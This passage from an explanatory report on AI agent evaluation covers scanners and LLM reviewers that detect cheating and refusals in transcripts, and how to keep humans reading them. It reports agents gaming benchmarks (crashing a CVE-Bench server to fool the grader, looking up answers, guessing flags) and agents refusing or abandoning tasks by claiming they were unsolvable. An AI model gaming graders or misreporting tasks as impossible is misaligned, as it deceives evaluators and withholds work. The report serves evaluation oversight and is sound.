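The effect on B4's score depends on how the refusals were distributed, because the published figure was the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. Its chance of at least one success is 89% if it tries all ten times (1 − 0.8^10) and 79% if it refuses three times. Refusals spread evenly across tasks would therefore lower the score only modestly, but the model would have no chance on any task it refused every time. There is some evidence that B4's refusals were concentrated in this second way, since it hardly used its programming or command-line tools on seven of ten tasks that no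 model solved.

Agents that gradually gave up were harder to count, because they said so in many ways. The researchers had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements such as a claim that the task was impossible. This worked better than giving it whole transcripts. Checking 90 failed runs for one statement cost about £30. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts would have cost around £2,100 per statement, or less if the solved runs were shorter. The researchers scanned only a subset, left out the models' hidden reasoning, and checked some results by hand without measuring the error rate. They acknowledge that statistical validation would have been better.

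### Turn the finding into a scanner

The paper by Dubois and colleagues, whose authors include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, organises this work into seven steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the logs.
3. Explore them, partly by reading.
4. Turn the original question into one about specific signals.
5. Build a scanner.
6. Validate it.
7. Use the results.

The fourth and sixth steps are the main additions to AISI's earlier study. "Why did the agent fail?" is too vague for a scanner. A reader who has seen agents call missing programs can instead ask whether missing tools caused the failures and search for the message "command not found". One careful reader may be enough to validate a scanner for facts like these, but judgements about harm or tone require several readers.

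The paper's worked example also shows how a good validation score can mislead. After a keyword search had missed many refusals, the researchers wrote a scanner with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. It agreed with a researcher's labels on 99% of 400 transcripts. But when the researchers reviewed these results, they noticed that some models abandoned tasks by claiming the tasks were unsolvable, so the definition of an indirect refusal had to be widened. The 99% score measured how well the scanner applied the old definition, so it could not show that the definition was incomplete.

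The researchers then tested the new version against the same validation set, although those transcripts had prompted the change. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating a rubric on transcripts that nobody used when writing it.

CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* gives more detail on building the scanner. It says that the agency contributed several of its practices to the joint paper, so the two sources are not independent support for the same advice. CAISI began with deliberately over-sensitive reviewer models, which might, for example, flag every internet search. People checked the flags, narrowed the rubric and stored their labels to test later versions. The stored labels save time, but people need to review them whenever the criteria change.

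CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the finished system. Three models receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating for that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. An "other" category covers new kinds. Each model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can find the evidence quickly. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

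Averaging models' scores reduces false alarms from any single model but can hide a real problem that only a minority of the models detect. If a model that finds nothing counts as zero, a case that one model rates 9 and the other two miss averages 3 and gets overlooked. Averaging is therefore a poor way to choose transcripts for people to read.

Several reviewer models can also agree on the wrong rule. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing model working without human labels rewrote the criteria a panel of LLM judges disagreed on most. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. CAISI's staff could catch this problem because they reviewed transcripts themselves as they refined the rubric.

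### Fix the fault, re-grade and publish the difference

Evaluators should first check whether the fault changed any scores. Kirgis and colleagues advise counting each behaviour separately in passed and failed runs, because cheating that occurs only in failed runs doesn't inflate the results. CAISI, for example, found that models often tried to guess the flags in Cybench but never succeeded.

On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through a specified software flaw. Some agents instead overwhelmed the server with data until it stopped responding, and the grader accepted this. NIST reports that at least 4.8% of runs succeeded through such cheats, compared with 0.3% on Cybench. Several models exploited the same few tasks, so the cheats could have affected a comparison of models on those tasks much more than the average suggests.

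The right fix may be to change the instructions. While reading transcripts, CAISI's staff realised that they had never told models not to look up Cybench answers online. Their CVE-Bench rules were too strict, forbidding models to look up "any additional information" even though staff considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. They rewrote both sets of rules, which also reduced false alarms from the reviewer models, and decided to run coding tests offline.

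If the fault is in the grader, the team can usually re-grade the stored runs. If it is in the instructions or tools, the team has to run the agents again, because they might have acted differently without the fault. For example, re-grading could not have shown what B4 would have done if it had attempted the tasks.

There is no neutral way to correct for runs in which an agent cheated. METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Two were the 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours that eWeek reported. The third, which discarded the cheating runs, was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, but publishing all of them let readers see how much the result depended on how METR treated cheating.

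A useful correction gives the old and new scores, the number of runs that changed in each direction, the version of the grader, and how people chose and read the transcripts. Sharing the transcripts lets outsiders find differences the evaluators didn't think to mention. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and didn't learn that other evaluators ran it offline until it read the transcripts they had posted.

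## Whether automation weakens the habit of reading, and how to protect it

No published study seems to have measured whether AI developers and evaluators read fewer transcripts than they used to. They usually publish how many runs they tested, and sometimes how many a monitor flagged, but rarely how many a person opened, so nobody can tell whether reading has declined. The available evidence comes from other kinds of work and from one AI company's study of its own staff.

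The concern predates language models. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and taking over requires skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge ran no experiment but drew on earlier research, including vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. That limit may not apply to reading transcripts, which is more active than watching a dial, but the basic argument does, because a team that automates its grading leaves people to find the faults its graders can't detect.

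Automation could weaken the habit of reading in four ways. There may be too many transcripts to read, people may read summaries instead, a grader's good record may make them less watchful, or they may lose the skill. The evidence and remedies differ for each.

### More transcripts than people can read

Reading the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in 2026 would take about 60,000 people a full working year at 15 minutes per transcript. CAISI warns that manual review can take prohibitively long, especially as agents work for longer on more complex tasks.

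In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from that February and August of staff using Claude Code, its coding agent. Between those months, the longest chain of tool calls without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Engineers also merged 67% more code changes per day when the company adopted Claude Code, so each person had more work to check.

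The one-third drop in human messages is the closest thing to a measured decline in human involvement, but it doesn't show that people read less, because an engineer who sends fewer messages may still read every change. The transcripts also record everyday programming rather than evaluations, and the models are now old.

A large number of runs is a weaker reason to stop reading transcripts than it seems, because the sample doesn't need to grow with it. If the reader recognises every fault, finding none in 100 random transcripts rules out a fault rate above 3%, whether there were 10,000 runs or 481 million. The workload grows mainly because each new grader, model or set of tasks needs its own sample. A team that tests four models on five benchmarks has 20 combinations to check, and reading 100 transcripts from each would take 500 hours.

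Sampling fails for serious but extremely rare events. An event that happened in one run out of a million would have happened about 481 times in Anthropic's records, but a sample of a few hundred runs would almost certainly contain none of them. Only software can search for such events, so automating the search doesn't replace any reading that people could have done.

### Summaries in place of the raw record

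A summary takes far less time to read than a transcript, but it leaves out whatever the model that wrote it treated as unimportant. Anthropic's engineers described a similar loss in their own work. One explained that people who debug a hard problem themselves learn how the system works by reading a lot of code and documentation that doesn't help to solve it. Claude takes them straight to the problem, so they learn less.

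This kind of incidental reading matters for spot-checks because it can reveal faults that nobody was looking for. For example, a summary of a ChatGPT answer would probably have left out a harmless "little goblin", and the researcher who noticed that OpenAI's models had a habit of mentioning goblins would have missed it.

Research on other decision aids suggests that people rely on them too much. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), covers studies of automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's advice without checking it. People overlooked problems the aid didn't flag and acted on wrong advice. Both experts and novices made these errors, and training and instructions did not prevent them.

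These results probably apply well to a reviewer who sees a monitor's verdict beside the transcript. They are less informative about someone who reads only a summary, because that person has no raw record to check it against. No published study seems to have compared how many grader faults people find from summaries and from full transcripts. A team could run a small test by giving some readers summaries and others full transcripts of the same runs, including runs with known grader faults.

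CAISI's reviewer models attach message numbers to each flag, so a person can check it against the raw text. This protects against false alarms, but it doesn't help with anything the models failed to flag.

### A good record and rare faults

People may check a system less carefully once it has worked well for a long time. One Anthropic engineer compared using Claude Code to using Google Maps, which the engineer first used only for unfamiliar routes and eventually used for the daily commute, trusting that the app had compared every option. Several people Anthropic interviewed described delegating more as their trust grew, but the interviews don't show whether those people also missed more mistakes.

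In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers did several flight-simulation tasks at once while watching for engine faults that an automated monitoring system missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, people did well in both conditions. The 2010 review also links complacency to competing tasks, and it reports that experts are susceptible and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

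The experiment lasted minutes and involved dials, while a team might trust a grader for months. Still, it suggests a simple precaution, setting aside time for people to read transcripts and do nothing else. Someone who reads them between other tasks is in the same position as the participants who did badly.

#### Rare targets

A reliable grader also makes faults rare, and people are more likely to miss rare things. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task, searching for tools among other everyday objects. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets the volunteers missed rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

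Experts also miss things more often when those things are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern among players of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

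| Who searched | Targets missed when common | Targets missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, simulated baggage | 7% (in half of images) | 30% (in 1% of images) |
| Radiologists, mammograms | 12% (in half of cases) | 30% (in normal screening work) |
| Players of a baggage game | 8% (items that appeared more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time) |

These results concern *r*, the chance that a reader recognises a fault. By the rule of three, a reader who finds no fault in a hundred transcripts can rule out a fault rate above 3.2% if *r* is 93%, above 4.3% if it is 70%, and above 11% if it is 27%. If a team measures *r* with a test set in which half the transcripts are faulty, its figure will probably be too high for ordinary reading, where most transcripts have no fault.

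The size of the effect may not carry over to transcripts. In some laboratory tasks, people get used to pressing the "no target" button and press it too quickly, and they often catch the mistake when allowed to correct their last answer. A reader who spends 20 minutes on a transcript and writes down a verdict is less likely to make that kind of mistake. But the radiologists also missed more cancers when cancer was rare, and they weren't rushing through a laboratory task. They may have been more alert in the later session because they knew it was a test, which would exaggerate the difference.

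If the effect applies to transcripts, readers will become less reliable as models improve. Luo and colleagues found that cheating can be common in one model and absent from a later one. Someone who reads hundreds of clean transcripts from newer models may be poorly prepared for the next model that cheats.

### Loss of skill

The most widely discussed evidence that AI weakens professional skills comes from a colonoscopy study that Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study's design. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible polyps. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

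Before the doctors got the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 procedures, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised and covered only a few months in one country, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the decline.

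A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
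| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, so the Norwegian result makes a loss that large unlikely among these doctors, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

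Several things could explain the difference. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had become worse at spotting those. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, and may never have relied on it much. In Poland, AI remained in routine use during the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI use weakens an expert's skill.

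The colonoscopy results are also weak evidence about how automation affects transcript reading. Finding a polyp means recognising a shape on a moving image within seconds, while finding a grader fault may require knowing an airline's refund policy. The doctors had already learned to work without AI, but many people who will check AI systems have never read transcripts in large numbers. The greater risk for them may be that they never learn the skill.

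Anthropic's interviews support this distinction. A senior engineer who had learned to program without AI said the risk to their skills would worry them more if they were earlier in their career. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was clever but dangerous in a way only an experienced person would recognise. The company calls the wider problem a "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Claude and may lose those skills by using it too much.

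Staff disagreed about how serious this is. Some said their skills were declining, while others said they had lost only unimportant ones or were learning faster than before. The survey collected opinions without testing skills, and it was not anonymous. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond.

### What AI organisations say they read

AISI makes the clearest commitment, since its staff manually review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, but it doesn't say how many they read or how they choose them. It expects manual review to become harder. Cheating by models adds verification work and delays results, and AISI warns that faster releases may pressure outside evaluators to proceed before they can check properly.

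In August 2025, more than half of the Anthropic staff surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. They described checking its output, especially when mistakes would be serious. This suggests most were still reading a good deal of what Claude produced, although they may have interpreted "fully delegate" in different ways. The survey did not cover reading evaluation transcripts.

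Two pieces of advice in Anthropic's guide for engineers seem to conflict. Anthropic advises teams to calibrate LLM judges closely against human experts, and adds that once the system is robust, "it's sufficient to use human review only occasionally". Later in the guide, Anthropic says it doesn't take evaluation scores at face value until someone has examined the evaluation in detail and read some transcripts.

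The two recommendations can be consistent, because the first is about how often people need to re-label outputs to check a judge, and the second is about what must happen before anyone trusts a particular result. A team could follow both by comparing its judge with experts every few months and reading some transcripts each time it reports a score.

The guide doesn't define "robust", which is a problem because a judge can become less reliable without any change to its code. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey did so when it graded stronger models. A team that reads only occasionally might not notice the decline for months. It is safer to treat a judge as robust only for the models and tasks on which people have recently checked it, and to check it again for each new model.

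The guide also mentions that Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, moved from manual grading to LLM graders. Its product team sets the criteria, and people periodically recalibrate the graders. The guide doesn't report how much less the staff now read or whether they miss more faults, so it doesn't show whether the change did any harm.

### How automation can increase reading

Automation can also lead people to read more by making reading easier and more productive. Tools such as Docent, from the research group Transluce, and Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, let researchers search and analyse large collections of transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues used Docent in their audit of tau-bench Airline, and its results gave them reasons to read closely.

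They also answer the objection that a model used to check other models needs checking itself. Looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader. This argument is reasonable, but the detection rates of Mohl and colleagues' scanners varied so widely that a scanner's competence needs testing for each use.

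Whether automation weakens the habit of reading also depends on what people would have read without it. Reading the roughly 2,490 SWE-bench Verified runs that CAISI scanned would have taken over 600 hours at 15 minutes each. CAISI would probably have read a small sample instead and missed most or all of the seven cheats it confirmed. In Anthropic's survey, staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, and the same is probably true of many transcript scans.

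Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis is lacking because it takes time and money to do well and evaluators face too little accountability for skipping it. They do not blame automation. If they are right, many teams never had a strong habit of reading for automation to weaken. Better tools would reduce the time and money needed, but they would not make evaluators more accountable.

A team that starts using a scanner to decide what to read risks eventually reading only what the scanner flags. The same software can be used either way, so the team's rules for using it matter more than which tool it chooses.

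### Protections

#### Planted faults

A team can test its readers by secretly adding transcripts with known faults to their ordinary work. The main precedent is airport security. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. It adds a fake image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener immediately if they have spotted it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

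Planted targets may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. In the control condition, one display in ten contained a T. In another, they added displays with feedback, either in one group or scattered among the others. Both arrangements helped people find more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms remained below 2.2%.

In a second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os, and this benefit was largest for the letter that appeared more often in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of each display. If this holds for transcripts, planting runs in which an agent looks up the answer will help readers notice other look-ups, but it won't help them notice a grader that failed to run.

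The number of planted items also matters. Becker and colleagues added 50 extra displays to 250 ordinary ones. When they scattered the extra displays, all 50 contained a target, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Doing the same with transcripts would use a sixth of the reading time on runs that provide no information about the grader.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. The only method that worked was giving people bursts of searches with common targets and feedback, and it increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Airport screening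 shows that planting known targets is practical on a large scale, but does not show that it works, since reported miss rates among baggage screeners have been as high as 95%.

For a small team, the main reason to plant faults is therefore to measure *r*. In the earlier weekly plan, readers open 40 transcripts. If the team adds three transcripts with planted faults each week, it will have about 20 results after seven weeks. If readers find 16 of 20, the estimate of *r* is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%, which is imprecise but much better than a guess.

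The simplest planted fault is a clearly successful run with its stored score changed to zero. The team can also delete the grader's entry from a log or add a step in which the agent copies the answer. Someone must keep a list of these transcripts, leave them out of any estimate of the grader's error rate, and remove them before anyone reuses the data. Inserting them before the monitor runs would also show whether later filters stop them from reaching a person.

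#### A random share that no model has screened

To find what its monitor misses, a team should spend part of its reading time on runs that a script draws at random from the whole set. Readers should get the raw text without a model's summary or verdict. In the weekly plan, the random half of the reading takes about five hours. The sample should include runs from every part of the set, because an agent might behave differently on tasks that people rarely inspect.

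Reading random transcripts protects against over-reliance on summaries, but it makes the problem of rare targets worse, since most random transcripts are clean. Planted faults can partly compensate by giving readers something to find. A second person can also read some of the same transcripts, though this doubles the reading time for each one, and Becker and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether a second searcher reduces the effect of rare targets.

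Random reading also gives people practice. Some Anthropic engineers occasionally do a task without Claude, even when they know Claude could do it, to keep their skills sharp. No one has tested whether this works, but reading a few unscreened transcripts each week is useful even if it doesn't preserve any skill.

#### Reading as a condition of publication

AISI's practice and Anthropic's rule both make reading part of producing a result. This is probably the best way to protect reading as volume grows, because otherwise it is the first thing a team under pressure will postpone. It also delays results, since reading the weekly plan's 40 transcripts takes one person about ten hours.

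A rule for reading transcripts works better if it sets a minimum number, requires random selection, and names someone who can block publication. Reviewers can easily satisfy a vaguer rule, such as "read some transcripts", by reading two short ones. The power to block publication matters because reading is useless if nobody acts on it, as OpenAI's testers found with the GPT-4o update.

Readers also need enough time to follow up on what they find. If the deadline allows exactly ten hours for 40 transcripts, someone who suspects a fault in the third has a reason to ignore it. If time runs out, publishing the result with a statement that checking is unfinished is more honest than letting the reader skim the remaining transcripts.

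#### Released logs

Publishing transcripts lets outsiders do some of the reading. Liu needed only a few days to find the HAL and tau2-bench errors in public records, but points out that even when records are open, someone still has to do the audit. HAL's errors remained on a public leaderboard until a volunteer recalculated the results, so published logs don't replace a team's own checks.

Developers have reasons not to publish everything, since test answers could end up in the training data of later models and transcripts may contain private information or trade secrets. Kirgis and colleagues argue that releasing logs should be the default. They propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset of tasks or, if that is impossible, the test's settings and the method people used to review the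 transcripts.

Corrections have to come with the data. HAL's notices are on its website, but someone who downloaded the records earlier may never see them. Liu recommends that the dataset include a machine-readable file listing each known error, the records it affects and how to correct them.

#### Reported counts

The easiest protection is to publish a few numbers with each score. Besides the share of runs graded, Liu proposes reporting the grader's version and the ratio of all logged usage to usage without nested calls. A ratio of exactly two would have exposed HAL's doubled costs. Each check takes a few lines of code. Liu also recommends that a re-grade stop with an error when too many replayed actions fail, so that the failure doesn't go unnoticed.

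The same line could include the human checks. For example:

| Reported item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Runs, and share graded | 1,000; 97% |
| Transcripts people read in full | 40, of which 20 at random |
| Random transcripts that no model had screened | 20 |
| Wrong grades in the random sample | 1 |
| Planted faults that readers found | 16 of 20 over seven weeks |

If several organisations published such figures for a few years, researchers could measure whether reading is declining. But a count of transcripts rewards skimming. Publishing the share of planted faults that readers found makes skimming harder to hide, because someone who opens 100 transcripts without reading them properly will miss most of the faults.
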